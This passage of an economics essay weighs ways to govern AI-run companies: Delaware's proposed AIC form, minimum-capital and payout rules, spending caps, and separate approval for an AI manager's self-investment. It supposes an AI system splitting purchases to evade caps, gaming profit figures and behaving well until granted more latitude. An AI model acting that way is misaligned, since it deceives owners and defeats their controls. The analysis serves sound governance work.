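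Delaware's bill goes beyond disclosure by requiring each AIC to have exactly one owner. No AIC could own another, and the state would dissolve any AIC that lost its owner. Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026) that the legal form would make an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable."

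The bill's rules on capital could work against the owner, though. An AIC must hold a minimum amount of cash, and it can't pay its owner if the payment would take it below that minimum. Suppose Hartwell were an AIC with a $20 million minimum. Once the system had spent the $55 million, only $25 million would be left, so the owner could take out at most $5 million. The owner would also have to put in more money if the company fell below the minimum, which resembles Kornai's soft budget constraint. An owner could avoid these rules by dissolving the company, but that is a drastic response to a wasteful purchase.

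Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, asks whether AI agents should have to hold assets so that they have something to lose if they behave badly. If governments required this, a large cash reserve would be a sign that an AI-run organization was obeying the law.

### Rules instead of measurements

Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual remedies for agency problems, including incentives and monitoring, may not work on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Owners could instead limit spending on self-expansion without trying to find out the reason for it.

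A compulsory payout of 60 percent of profit would leave Hartwell with exactly the $40 million its good projects need this year, and shareholders would avoid the $3 million loss. But if Hartwell had $70 million of good projects next year and only $40 million to fund them, it would need another $30 million. If fees and discounts took 8 percent of any new money, it would have to raise $32.6 million to get that amount, at a cost of $2.6 million. The rule is therefore worth having only if years with few good projects are at least about as common as years with many.

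The required payout also needs to be based on a figure that the manager can't shrink. If the system moved the $55 million into agent time, profit would fall to $45 million and the required payout to $27 million. A payout of 20 percent of revenue would stay at $60 million, but it would hurt a company whose costs had risen for honest reasons. Either version would need a limit on borrowing.

**Spending caps.** A cap of $60 million on new investment and self-improvement together would cover Hartwell's good projects and its usual $20 million of improvements. A bank or cloud provider can enforce the cap by refusing payments or computing time, without understanding the company. But the cap would again block good projects that exceed it, and a system inclined to grow may treat it as a budget to use up.

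Caps on single purchases would fail, because an AI system could split $55 million into 550,000 purchases of $100. The limit has to apply to total spending, including future payments on long contracts, and to the access of both the manager and the agents below it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness. This would block fewer good projects at reliable companies, but it would give a self-serving system a reason to behave well until its limit was high.

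**Separate approval for self-investment.** Hartwell's system could spend freely on customers' routes but would need permission to enlarge or improve itself. The main drawback is delay. If the board meets every 13 weeks, a proposal waits 6.5 weeks on average. For an improvement that would save $50,000 a week, that delay loses about $325,000. Ten such delays a year would cost more than the $3 million that the rule was meant to save. Weekly review would cost much less, if the owners could find someone able to judge the proposals.

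An AI reviewer would be even quicker, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that an AI auditor with the same assumptions as the agent it checks will miss the same errors and create false confidence. Shareholders should at least choose a reviewer from a different developer and test it with flawed proposals, as they could test the board.

Someone would also have to decide whether work needs approval when it both serves customers and improves the system. Requiring approval would make customers wait longer for their routes, but exempting such work would let the system do much of its self-improvement while serving customers.
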